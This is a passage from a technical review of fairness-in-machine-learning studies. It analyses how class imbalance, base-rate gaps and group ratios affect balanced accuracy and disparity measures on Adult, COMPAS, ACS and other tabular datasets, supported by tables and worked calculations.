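Class imbalance may still have contributed to the loss of balanced accuracy on Adult, in a less obvious way. Kobayashi and Nakao report each disparity as both a difference and a ratio, so readers can estimate how the plain classifier behaved.

For demographic parity, the disparity was 0.28 as a difference and 0.74 as a share of the overall selection rate. If both figures are for the same disadvantaged group, the overall selection rate was 0.28 / 0.74, or about 38 percent. The same calculation for the other criteria gives a true positive rate of about 88 percent and a false positive rate of about 21 percent. These rates also imply a selection rate of 38 percent, and a balanced accuracy of 0.84, close to the reported 0.82.

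The classifier therefore predicted a high income for far more people than actually had one. The conventional classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on Adult selected only about 20 percent of people. A selection rate of 38 percent suggests a threshold well below 0.5, closer to the 0.25 that is ideal for balanced accuracy on Adult.

On Adult, a fairness method that minimises overall error rather than balanced error would move the threshold back towards 0.5 and lose balanced accuracy even if it had no disparity to remove. Li and colleagues' classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 0.768 without any mitigation. The ordinary correction for sex scored almost the same, 0.77, so a change of threshold could explain some of the initial fall from 0.82. On COMPAS, the best thresholds for accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same, so this problem hardly arises.

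The same mechanism can't explain the fall to 0.74 with the extension, because the extension chooses its thresholds for balanced accuracy. When Kobayashi and Nakao relaxed the disparity limit on Adult, balanced accuracy recovered to slightly below 0.82, so the strict limit of 0.03 caused most of the loss.

With a loose limit on demographic parity, adversarial debiasing reduced the disparity to 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the plain classifier, and kept balanced accuracy almost as high as the plain classifier's. Under equalized odds, however, the disparity was still 0.16 once balanced accuracy had recovered, and reducing it to 0.03 lowered balanced accuracy by nearly 8 points.

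Class imbalance also makes a limit on ratios harder to meet. If a classifier selects 38 percent of people, a ratio limit of 0.03 allows a group's selection rate to differ from the average by only 1.1 percentage points, while a difference limit of 0.03 allows 3 points. With adversarial debiasing on Adult, the extension exceeded every ratio limit up to 0.15 but only the 0.03 difference limit. However, balanced accuracy under equalized odds was 0.74 with either kind of limit, so the choice between them does not explain that result.

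#### Equalized odds and the two kinds of accuracy

A formula in Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, shows more exactly where the class ratio enters. Under strict equalized odds, the best correction of finished predictions chooses the shared TPR and FPR that minimise

(1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false positive + π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a false negative

If both errors count equally, this expression is the error rate. The correction is limited to pairs of TPR and FPR that every group's scores can produce. A group's *ROC curve* shows its possible pairs as the threshold moves, and random decisions can produce the pairs between points on the curve. If the ROC curves stay fixed, the class ratio changes only the weights on the two errors, not which pairs are possible.

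Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so the highest balanced accuracy possible under strict equalized odds does not depend directly on the class ratio. The class ratio can still matter if training on imbalanced data changes the ROC curves, or if the correction optimises plain accuracy.

Suppose every group's scores allow the following two choices, both of which satisfy equalized odds:

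| Choice | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at Adult's π | Accuracy at COMPAS's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive predictions | 10% | 60% | 75% | 82.6% | 73.7% |
| More positive predictions | 25% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% | 80.4% |

A method that maximises plain accuracy would take the first choice on Adult and the second on COMPAS. On Adult, it would lose 5 points of balanced accuracy for no gain in fairness, even though the scores and available error rates are the same for both datasets. Someone comparing the datasets might then attribute the loss to a conflict between fairness and accuracy, when the loss arose because the method maximised plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy.

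#### A more imbalanced dataset

Langenberg and colleagues compared Law School with COMPAS, using reweighing as the fairness method, and did not find that class imbalance increased the loss of balanced accuracy. If it always did, the effect should be strong in Law School, where most students pass the bar exam. In the table, the demographic parity gap is the selection rate of white people minus that of black defendants (COMPAS) or non-white students (Law School).

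| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no mitigation | 67.5% | 66.9% | 26.1 points |
| COMPAS, reweighing | 65.5% | 65.6% | −4.3 points |
| Law School, no mitigation | 95.2% | 56.6% | 6.1 points |
| Law School, reweighing | 95.0% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Law School, tuned for balanced accuracy | 79.3% | 81.3% | 41.0 points |

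Reweighing lowered both plain and balanced accuracy on COMPAS. On Law School, it barely changed plain accuracy but raised balanced accuracy by 16.5 points. The size of that increase is surprising because reweighing leaves the total weight of each label unchanged. One dataset is not enough to support a general rule, and the comparison also has confounders, including a much larger initial gap on COMPAS.

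The last row shows how much the choice of score can affect the disparity before any mitigation. The unmitigated classifier predicts that nearly everyone will pass, so selection rates can't differ much between groups. Tuning it for balanced accuracy raised the gap in selection rates from 6 to 41 points. On COMPAS, the same settings were best for both scores, and the gap hardly changed.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment on Adult. A classifier tuned for balanced accuracy can start with a larger disparity on an imbalanced dataset, which leaves more for a fairness method to remove. The class ratio would then contribute to the loss through the researcher's choice of starting classifier.

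### Unequal classifiers and unequal limits

The choice of starting classifier can distort comparisons within a dataset too. Cruz and Hardt identify two common mistakes in tests of fairness methods: comparing methods that rely on classifiers of different quality, and comparing results at different levels of disparity. Both affect the experiment on Adult and COMPAS.

Adversarial debiasing trains its own classifier, whereas the methods that correct finished predictions start from a logistic regression. If the two classifiers differ in quality, their results will differ even without any mitigation. On Adult, the ordinary versions of adversarial debiasing increased the disparity in equal opportunity compared with the plain classifier. Kobayashi and Nakao suggest a related reason, which is that a method that looks effective beside a weak baseline can look ineffective beside a stronger one. Their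 plain classifier scored 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the one in the paper that introduced adversarial debiasing.

The second mistake affects the comparison of 0.77 with 0.74. The extension had lower balanced accuracy but also lower disparity across the four groups. Tightening the limit on the ordinary method might have reduced its balanced accuracy as well. A fair comparison would show the balanced accuracy of both versions at the same disparity. Comparing Adult with COMPAS fairly would require this for both datasets, but Kobayashi and Nakao varied the limit only on Adult.

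#### Comparing models after unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt propose *unprocessing* as a way to put different methods on an equal footing. Suppose a method has produced a fair but less accurate classifier, and another classifier is more accurate but less fair. One can compare them as follows:

1. Keep the scores that each classifier gives to people, and discard its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Choose a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, without any fairness requirement.
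3. Compare the accuracy of the resulting classifiers. This shows which has the better scores.
4. Apply the same equalized odds limit to both sets of scores, and compare accuracy again.

The last step requires a method that can meet approximate limits. With a limit of 0.05, for example, true positive rates and false positive rates may each differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. Cruz and Hardt find the most accurate thresholds for any such limit by linear programming, a standard way to optimise a quantity under constraints.

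One study trained 11,000 models in experiments on six datasets, which were a survey of medical spending and the five ACS tasks that Ding and colleagues built. Each experiment covered 20 combinations of classifier and fairness method, with 50 settings for each combination. The fairness methods included LFR and ExpGrad.

In every experiment, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. The result applies to equalized odds on tabular data, and other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which adjusting the thresholds is not optimal. Still, it suggests that much of the accuracy lost by more complicated methods on such data is avoidable. If a complicated method loses more accuracy on Adult than on COMPAS, this may be because the method suits COMPAS better, rather than because fairness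 requires a greater loss on Adult.

A classifier trained for fairness sometimes also has the best scores. On three of the five ACS tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Comparing such a model with a weaker ordinary classifier could make it seem that fairness increases accuracy. Cruz and Hardt note that some fairness methods use much more computing time, which may improve their scores. ExpGrad, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees.

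Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its measurement problems and label leakage. Their smallest dataset, the medical survey, had 49,075 people, slightly more than Adult, and its results had the widest confidence intervals of the six datasets. COMPAS has an eighth as many people as the survey, so readers can have little confidence in small differences between methods on it.

#### Disparities across the five census tasks

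The same experiments provide a rough check on whether imbalanced datasets have larger disparities. The next table gives the most accurate model's disparity between white and black people, measured as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The label shares come from the full ACS tasks.

| Task | Share of the commoner label | Equalized odds disparity |
|---|---|---|
| ACSTravelTime | 56.3% | below 0.10 |
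| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | below 0.01 |
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 0.16 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70.2% | below 0.10 |
| ACSMobility | 73.6% | below 0.01 |

The two smallest disparities occur in one of the most balanced tasks and in the most imbalanced one, while the largest occurs at an intermediate class ratio. The class ratio alone is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the disparity. Five tasks are too few to rule out an effect of π, especially as they also differ in base-rate gaps and predictability.

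Adding Asian people and a group of people of other races to the comparison on ACSIncome raised the disparity from 0.16 to 0.38, because the measure takes the largest gap between any two groups. The prediction task and the income threshold stayed the same. Researchers who compare four groups on one dataset and two on another could therefore find a large difference in disparity that has little to do with either dataset's class ratio.

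### Forty-four datasets

With many more datasets, researchers can try to relate the effects of mitigation to several dataset properties at once. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software to prepare them consistently. The datasets range from 118 to more than 3.2 million rows.

A *scenario* in FairGround is a dataset combined with a choice of protected attributes. Adult with sex as the protected attribute is one scenario, and Adult with race is another. The collection yields 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues tested seven fairness methods and a logistic regression without mitigation on each scenario, using five random splits of the data, which produced 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

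They measured balanced accuracy, F1, the demographic parity gap and what they call the equalized odds difference. Their formula for the last compares only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap. For each method, they calculated how much these scores differed from those of the logistic regression.

Many changes were no larger than 0.01, so a popular fairness method often had almost no effect. Where a method did reduce disparities, accuracy often fell. LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Grid search trains several classifiers on differently weighted data and picks the one with the best trade-off. LFR sometimes failed completely, for example by leaving only one label in the training data.

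On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure, but each of them was the best on at least one dataset in the full collection. A researcher who tested only on the usual three datasets could therefore dismiss a method that works well elsewhere.

#### Which properties predicted the effects

To find out why results differed, Simson and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for each method. Each forest predicted the method's effect using only properties of the scenario, including the number of rows, missing values, types of columns, group sizes and base rates. The researchers then measured the *importance* of each property, which is roughly how much it helped the forest make its predictions.

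Across all seven methods, changes in the equal opportunity gap depended on how well the other features predict the protected attribute. The researchers measured this by training another random forest to predict, for example, a person's sex from the remaining columns. The base-rate gap, by contrast, was critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less on how predictable the protected attribute was and more on the shares of binary and integer columns.

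The overall base rate π was also one of the properties the forests could use. Simson and colleagues do not mention it when they discuss the results, and they name the features' link to the protected attribute as the main pattern. This omission does not show that π had no effect, and there are reasons for caution even with a ranking of importance.

The forests received both π and the base rate of each group, and these base rates together with the group sizes determine π. When inputs contain overlapping information, a random forest can use any of them, which divides the importance among them. A low rank for π could therefore mean that the forest used the group base rates instead. Importance also has no direction, so a high rank for π would not show whether mitigation works better or worse on imbalanced data, or whether the relation reverses when positives become the majority.

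Another limitation is that FairGround counts some versions of the same dataset separately. It has three versions of COMPAS, four of Bank Marketing and four of German Credit, and each ACS task appears in two sizes. Merging these versions leaves about 26 datasets, three of them artificial. The 136 scenarios overlap even more, since several can use the same people and labels. Any apparent effect of π is therefore based on far fewer than 136 separate class ratios.

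Unequal classifiers are a problem here too. Simson and colleagues compare adversarial debiasing, which trains a neural network, with a logistic regression. The method's results depend on column types, but this may partly reflect how well a neural network predicts compared with a logistic regression, rather than how well the debiasing works. The researchers describe their experiments as illustrations of what the collection makes possible, not as definitive benchmarks.

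Adult and COMPAS differ in how strongly their features reveal the protected attribute. Adult lists people as husbands or wives, whereas the criminal records in COMPAS give much weaker clues about sex. A classifier can use such clues even when researchers remove the protected attribute, which can increase the disparity that a fairness method has to reduce.

A follow-up analysis could use the same 5,440 models to test the effect of the class ratio more directly. It would need to count each dataset once, compare methods with classifiers of the same type, and examine losses at equal levels of disparity. It could then estimate whether losses rise or fall with π among datasets with similar base-rate gaps and predictability. However, there are only about 26 distinct datasets, and few would be similar enough in both respects to give a precise estimate.

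## Experiments that change the class ratio

Real datasets that differ only in the class ratio π are hard to find, but researchers can make such datasets by sampling people from one dataset in chosen proportions. Two studies changed π while giving both groups the same base rate. Several others changed the base-rate gap or the group ratio.

### Every possible result for 56 people

Brzezinski and colleagues began by listing every possible pair of confusion matrices for 56 imaginary people in two groups, without using a dataset or a classifier. The eight counts must add up to 56, which allows 553,270,671 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the difference between the groups in accuracy, selection rate, TPR, FPR, precision, and the share of negative predictions that are correct. They then compared how often each difference was exactly zero, which they call perfect fairness, and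 how often it was undefined because of division by zero.

The next table works out two of these measures for two groups of 28 people.

| | 2 positives (π = 3.6%) | 28 positives (π = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap is zero | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Equal opportunity gap is zero | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| Equal opportunity gap has no value | 60.0% | 0.2% |

If a dataset has only two positives and both are in the same group, the other group's TPR is undefined. If each group has one, each TPR is either 0 or 1, and the two are equal half the time. The same problem affects the FPR gap when negatives are rare. Selection rates and accuracies avoid this problem because they are calculated over everyone in a group. The two measures based on precision are the most erratic, and their values are also skewed in one direction when the groups differ in size. The group ratio has little effect on the chance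 that a measure equals zero, though measures are often undefined when a group is very small.

The list gives every combination equal weight, so a classifier that is wrong about nearly everyone counts as much as one that is right about nearly everyone. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this choice as the one that makes the fewest assumptions. The percentages therefore describe how coarse a measure becomes, not how often a real classifier is fair. The researchers acknowledge that using a total of 56 people also inflates the number of zeros and missing values.

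### Adult with 1 to 99 percent positives

Brzezinski and colleagues then drew subsets of 1,100 people from Adult. In one series, half the people were women, and the share with a high income took 15 values from 1 to 99 percent. In the other, half had a high income and the share of women took the same 15 values. Men and women always had equal base rates. With 10 percent positives, for example, a subset needs 55 women and 55 men with a high income, and 495 of each with a low one. (The paper's own example for this case mistakenly gives the numbers for a subset with 10 percent women and 50 percent positives.)

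They trained six kinds of classifier with default settings: nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. They repeated the training 50 times for each subset, each time with a different random third of the people as the test set.

The gaps in accuracy and selection rate between men and women were the most stable as π changed. The equal opportunity gap became unstable when few people had a high income, and the FPR gap became unstable when few had a low income. The two precision measures were the least stable because they depend on how many people the classifier selects or rejects, and a classifier trained on very imbalanced data may select almost nobody. With 1 percent positives, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted no high incomes in any of the 50 repetitions. Changing the share of women had much less effect on all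 six measures.

Much of the instability comes from the small number of positives in each test set. A test set has 363 people, so with 1 percent positives it contains about two high earners of each sex, and the TPR for each sex can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. With 10 percent positives, it contains about 18 of each sex, or 36 in total. Adult's usual test set has 15,060 complete rows, so π would have to fall to about 0.24 percent before it contained that few positives. The experiment therefore gives no reason to distrust equal opportunity gaps between men and women on the full dataset.

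The supplementary tables bear more directly on the comparison with COMPAS. They report each classifier's TPR and a column labelled AUC, which seems to come from yes-or-no predictions and so equals balanced accuracy. The TNR and plain accuracy follow from these. The results for the random forest are:

| Positives | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 99.9% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
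| 10% | 30.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 51.1% | 93.9% | 72.5% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 68.6% | 90.4% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 58.2% | 76.7% | 87.8% |

Adult's real share of positives lies between 20 and 30 percent. The forest's balanced accuracy is 10.5 points lower at 20 percent positives and 3.5 points lower at 30 percent than with balanced labels, before any fairness method is applied. As positives become rarer, the forest misses more of them while its plain accuracy rises. The effect depends on the classifier. Naive Bayes predicted much worse, but its balanced accuracy stayed between 62 and 64 percent from 10 to 50 percent positives. All subsets have 1,100 people, so those with a smaller share of positives also have fewer positives to learn from, and the experiment cannot separate these two influences.

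Brzezinski and colleagues recommend the gaps in accuracy and selection rate as the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. But these gaps are steady when positives are rare partly because the positives then have little effect on them. Suppose 10 percent of each group are positive. A classifier that identifies every positive in group A and none in group B, with no other errors, has an equal opportunity gap of 100 points, but its gaps in accuracy and selection rate are only 10 points. If 50 percent of each group were positive, those two gaps would be 50 points.

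Equal base rates for men and women make the effect of the class ratio easier to isolate, but they remove the base-rate gap found in the real data. Brzezinski and colleagues also applied no fairness method, so they did not measure any accuracy loss from mitigation.

### When one group is harder to predict

Groups with equal base rates can still have different selection rates if the features predict the label better for one group than for the other. In the Purdue University doctoral thesis *Identifying Induced Bias in Machine Learning*, Haider (2024) found that π can then determine which group has the higher selection rate. Haider generated artificial college applicants with two features, a test score and a grade average, which separated positives from negatives less clearly in the disadvantaged group. The table shows the advantaged group's selection rate minus the disadvantaged group's for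 naive Bayes, in percentage points.

| Positives in both groups | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 | 6.7 | −4.0 |
| 40% | 14.7 | 2.7 | −16.2 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 0.5 | −22.9 |
| 60% | 15.2 | −3.7 | −32.6 |
| 80% | 10.9 | −6.5 | −48.8 |

The classifier selects more of the advantaged group when positives are rare and more of the disadvantaged group when they are common. In the latter case, this is largely because it accepts people who do not have the positive label. An extreme case suggests why. If the features carried no information about group B, the best estimate of each member's chance of having the positive label would be the group's base rate. A classifier with a threshold of one half would then reject all of them at a base rate of 40 percent and accept all of them at 60 percent.

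With ten features, the demographic parity gap for naive Bayes never exceeded 2 points, but the FPR gap still grew from 7 to 38 points. Decision trees did not follow this trend. Haider also tested two classifiers designed for fairness, one of which kept the demographic parity gap within 1.5 points at every π, while its FPR gap grew from 8 to 34 points with two features.

### COMPAS with equal base rates

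Haider ran a similar test on COMPAS, with no rearrest as the positive label. About 61 percent of white defendants and 48 percent of black defendants have this label. Haider first equalised the base rates in the training data by using SMOTE to add artificial black defendants without a rearrest. SMOTE creates each new record by choosing a point between two similar real ones. For naive Bayes, this reduced the FPR gap from 37 to 24 points and the equal opportunity gap from 28 to 13, but much of the disparity remained.

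Haider then set π to 25, 50 and 75 percent, in one version by adding black defendants without a rearrest and in another by adding white defendants with one. These are the results for the second version:

| π | Selection rate, white | Selection rate, black | Difference | Ratio | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 10.2 points | 0.52 | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 62.4% | 41.6% | 20.8 points | 0.67 | 21.8 points |
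| 75% | 89.0% | 81.9% | 7.1 points | 0.92 | 7.8 points |

Haider concludes that selection rates become more favourable to black defendants as π rises. This is true of the ratio between the rates, but the difference between them is largest when the labels are balanced. The first version has the same pattern, with differences of 10.8, 24.1 and 13.4 points. Giving COMPAS roughly Adult's class ratio therefore halves the demographic parity gap when it is measured as a difference, but makes it worse when it is measured as a ratio.

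When π is 25 percent, the classifier is right about 74 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it always predicted rearrest. The published rates imply a balanced accuracy of about 58 to 61 percent for both racial groups at all three values of π. That agrees with the results for naive Bayes on Adult, though a random forest might have behaved differently. Haider split the data into training and test sets after adding the artificial defendants, so the test sets contain some of them and the error rates may not hold for real defendants.

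The thesis also makes the mistake of comparing accuracies between groups without accounting for their class ratios. The number of juvenile felonies alone predicts the label with 61 percent accuracy for white defendants and 50 percent for black defendants, which the thesis treats as evidence that the feature suits white defendants better. But always predicting no rearrest is also right for 61 percent of white defendants, so the feature does not improve accuracy for them. The number of prior offences predicts the label with 65 percent accuracy for white defendants and 60 percent for black defendants. The best constant guess is right for 61 percent of white and 52 percent of black defendants, so this feature improves accuracy more for black defendants.

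### Changing the base-rate gap and the group ratio

*Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Goel and Ash, 2022) uses about 1.5 million criminal convictions in Wisconsin. The positive label is a new offence within two years, and the base rates are 46 percent for black defendants and 40 percent for white defendants. The researchers made five versions of the training data by removing random records. The values of π below are estimates based on the published counts and the assumption that defendants of other races stayed in the data.

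| Training data | Black share of the two groups | Base-rate gap | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 6 points | 42% |
| Fewer white defendants | 76% | 6 points | 45% |
| Equal group sizes | 50% | 6 points | 44% |
| Equal base rates | 24% | 0 points | 41% |
| Wider base-rate gap | 28% | 12 points | 39% |
| Equal sizes and base rates | 50% | 0 points | 46% |

The design changes the group ratio and the base-rate gap a great deal but π only slightly. The version with equal group sizes and equal base rates produced the largest disparities, which the researchers call surprising and do not explain. One possible reason is that this version has the highest π of the five, so more people may cross the threshold for a high-risk prediction, which leaves more room for the groups' rates to differ. This is only a guess, because the differences in π are so small.

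Across all their experiments, Li, Goel and Ash found that changes to the data often altered the disparities without a matching change in accuracy. The disparities also depended on the classifier. On the original data, boosted trees were right for 65.9 percent of defendants and logistic regression for 64.6 percent, but the trees had an FPR gap of 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for logistic regression, and a TPR gap of 3.2 points, compared with 0.9. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 cases usually changed the scores by less than a point, which suggests that Adult's larger size affects the precision of its results more than their average.

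Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, varied the same two quantities and included fairness methods. They trained about 3,000 neural networks on Adult and on coloured images of handwritten digits. For the digits, even numbers are the positive class and the background colour, blue or red, stands for the group. In the "imbalanced" setting, the share of blue images falls from 50 percent to as little as 0.1 percent, equally among even and odd digits, which changes the group ratio. In the "correlated" setting, 10 percent of even digits and 90 percent of odd digits are blue, which creates a base-rate gap of about 80 percentage points and leaves π near one half.

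The experiments on Adult compare age groups and vary the cutoff age between them without changing the labels. One cutoff puts 6 percent of high earners and 36 percent of everyone else in the disadvantaged group. At Adult's usual overall proportion of high earners (π), about 5 percent of the disadvantaged group and 33 percent of the other group are high earners.

All the test sets had equal numbers of each group and label. On both datasets, shrinking the disadvantaged group made every model less accurate for that group and less fair, and widening the base-rate gap was more harmful. The Adult results are harder to interpret because moving the age limit also changes who belongs to the group. Reddy and colleagues picked the best settings separately for each score, so the accuracy and fairness they report for a method may come from two different models and can't show how much accuracy was lost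 by making a model fairer.

One training set of digits with 0.1 percent blue images had only 25 of them. Enlarging the dataset up to 1,000 times at the same ratio helped one of the fairness methods, though not enough to match its results on balanced data, and an ordinary network gained little from the extra images. In another test on the digits, the position of a small box replaced the background colour as the mark of the group. The base-rate gap was again about 80 points, but most models' fairness fell less. The effect of a base-rate gap therefore depends on how easily a model can detect the group from the features.

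### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found that the effect of faulty labels depends on how easily a classifier can detect which group a person belongs to, which differs greatly between Adult and COMPAS. In one experiment, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as a biased record-keeper might. They did not change the test data. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for a logistic regression without mitigation, averaged over ten runs.

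| Change to the disadvantaged group | Adult, sex | Adult, marital status | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 36 | 17 |
| 80% of people removed | 9 | 37 | 16 |
| Everyone removed | 21 | 29 | 16 |
| 20% of positive labels flipped | 21 | 43 | 21 |
| All positive labels flipped | 55 | 63 | 15 |

Removing 80 percent of the women in Adult hardly changed the gap. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative more than doubled it, although this changed only about 0.7 percent of all training rows. The flips lowered the women's recorded base rate from 11 to 9 percent and the overall positive rate π by less than a point, so class imbalance cannot explain the larger gap.

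On COMPAS, the class ratio changes far more than on Adult, but the equal opportunity gap changes far less. Black defendants make up about 60 percent of the two groups, so flipping all their positive labels lowers π in the training data from about 53 to 24 percent, close to Adult's. The gap only falls from 17 to 15 points. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this difference to how well the other features predict group membership. A classifier trained to guess sex from the remaining features in Adult has an AUC of 0.93, while one that guesses race in COMPAS has an AUC of 0.69. The income classifier can therefore apply the false labels mainly to women. The COMPAS classifier cannot tell the groups apart as well, so the false labels lower the true positive rates of both Black and white defendants, and the gap barely changes.

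Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overstate the harm from underrepresentation, and that when a few labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for the second claim is uneven. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap by 13 points for marital status but only 1 point for sex, with a standard deviation of 8.

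Other researchers have found that group size has a larger effect. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, shrank one group in a simulation from 3,000 people to 60, enlarged the other accordingly, and kept the base rates equal. The equal opportunity gap generally rose, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Their theory may explain why results differ, since the group ratio changes the predicted probability for a given set of features only if people with those features have different chances of being positive depending on their group. If their chances are the same, a model can learn the right rule from either group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, similarly show that training on the wrong group ratio introduces no bias if the same model is best for both groups.

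### What the designs isolate together

| Experiment | What changes | Base-rate gap | Fairness methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult subsets of 1,100 | π or group ratio | Zero | None |
| Artificial applicants | π | Zero | Two |
| COMPAS with artificial defendants | π | Zero | None |
| Wisconsin convictions | Group ratio or base-rate gap | 0 to 12 points | None |
| Coloured digits | Group ratio or base-rate gap | 0 to 98 points | Seven variants |
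| Removed people and flipped labels | Group ratio or one group's recorded base rate | Varies | None |

When base rates differ between groups, changing the group ratio also changes π. For instance, removing all women from Adult raises π from 25 to 31 percent. This doesn't happen in the Adult subsets, where men and women have equal base rates. Results on these subsets and on Haider's data show that changing π can change error rates and disparities even when base rates are equal. The direction of the change depends on the measure, and the effect on balanced accuracy depends on the classifier.

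In all three experiments that vary π on its own, the base-rate gap is zero, unlike in the real Adult and COMPAS data. A researcher could use the same sampling method to vary π with a nonzero gap, for example by keeping men's base rate 10 points above women's while raising π from 10 to 90 percent.

The larger omission is how the accuracy lost to mitigation changes with π. Reddy and colleagues tested fairness methods but did not vary π. Haider did both on the artificial applicants but reported accuracy only as a difference between groups, so the total loss is unknown. The experiment that moved Adult's income threshold measured the loss but changed more than π. Rebalancing only the training data is a narrower test. It leaves the people in the test set unchanged and isolates how the mix of labels affects what a classifier learns.

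## Experiments that rebalance the training data

Researchers can correct class imbalance in the training data and still test the classifier on data in its original proportions. On Adult, giving the two labels equal weight raises balanced accuracy but usually widens the gaps between men and women. Giving them equal weight within each sex can narrow the gaps while lowering plain accuracy by several points. The labels in COMPAS are already nearly balanced, so weighting them equally overall changes little, and weighting them equally within each group lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

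### Ways to rebalance a dataset

*Undersampling* randomly removes examples of the more common label until both labels are equally frequent. On Adult, it would discard 25,468 low-income examples, more than half the dataset. *Random oversampling* copies examples of the rarer label. It loses no data, but a classifier may memorise the examples that appear several times.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which Haider used to add black defendants to COMPAS, makes each artificial example in three steps:

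1. Pick a random example with the rarer label.
2. Find its nearest neighbours with the same label, often five of them.
3. Choose one neighbour at random, and place a new example at a random point between the two.

A point a quarter of the way from a 40-year-old who works 50 hours a week to a 44-year-old who works 42 is a 41-year-old who works 48. Two occupations have no point between them, so a variant called SMOTE-NC uses the most common category among the neighbours.

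*Reweighting* changes how much each example counts in training without changing the examples themselves. The next table shows three sets of weights applied to Adult, starting from the counts Dablain and colleagues give for each combination of sex and label. Each set keeps the weighted total at 48,842.

| | Unweighted | Labels equal overall | Sex and label independent | Labels equal within each sex |
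|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 9,918 | 20,725 | 7,813 | 16,325 |
| Women, high income | 1,769 | 3,696 | 3,874 | 8,096 |
| Men, low income | 22,732 | 14,941 | 24,837 | 16,325 |
| Women, low income | 14,423 | 9,480 | 12,318 | 8,096 |
| Base rate of men | 30.4% | 58.1% | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Base rate of women | 10.9% | 28.1% | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Overall base rate π | 23.9% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 50.0% |

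Giving the two labels equal total weight widens the base-rate gap from 19 to 30 points. Each high earner gets a weight of 2.09, and 85 percent of high earners are men, so most of the added weight goes to men. The reweighing method described at the start makes sex and label independent, which removes the base-rate gap and leaves π unchanged. Giving the labels equal weight within each sex removes the gap and also balances the classes, but it requires large weights for some people. A woman with a high income gets a weight of 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a man with a high income.

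### Equal labels overall

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) tested four ordinary balancing techniques on Adult with a logistic regression, changing only the training data. The table gives the median results, with gaps between men and women in percentage points. The *average odds difference* is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and balanced accuracy is calculated from those two rates. KMeans-SMOTE applies SMOTE inside clusters of similar people. The method in the last row is discussed below.

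| Training data | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 42% | 7% | 67.5% | 21 | 24 | 12 |
| Undersampling | 76% | 74% | 23% | 75.5% | 37 | 36 | 9 |
| Random oversampling | 75% | 74% | 24% | 75.0% | 35 | 34 | 8 |
| SMOTE | 70% | 70% | 25% | 72.5% | 33 | 37 | 17 |
| KMeans-SMOTE | 74% | 73% | 24% | 74.5% | 36 | 35 | 8 |
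| Fair-SMOTE | 73% | 71% | 25% | 73.0% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four ordinary techniques identified many more high earners and raised balanced accuracy by 5 to 8 points, but lowered plain accuracy by 7 to 13 points. F1 rose from 0.54 to between 0.58 and 0.64, though SMOTE's 0.64 should be about 0.58, judging by its precision and true positive rate. The gaps in selection rates and true positive rates grew by 10 points or more.

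Chakraborty and colleagues say that all four techniques made fairness worse, but in their table the average odds difference fell with three of them. This drop is hard to reconcile with the other columns. With undersampling, the equal opportunity difference is 36 points and the average odds difference is 9, which would mean that women without a high income got false positives at least 18 points more often than men without a high income. Men and women would then have similar selection rates, but the gap in the table is 37 points.

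The result also depends on the classifier. With a random forest, SMOTE raised the true positive rate on Adult from 51 to 61 percent, left accuracy at 83 percent, and narrowed both gaps by one percentage point.

Dablain and colleagues ran a similar comparison on both datasets. They included reweighing and their own method, Fair Oversampling, which adds artificial examples until the labels are equally common within each sex. These are their results for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between the two classes:

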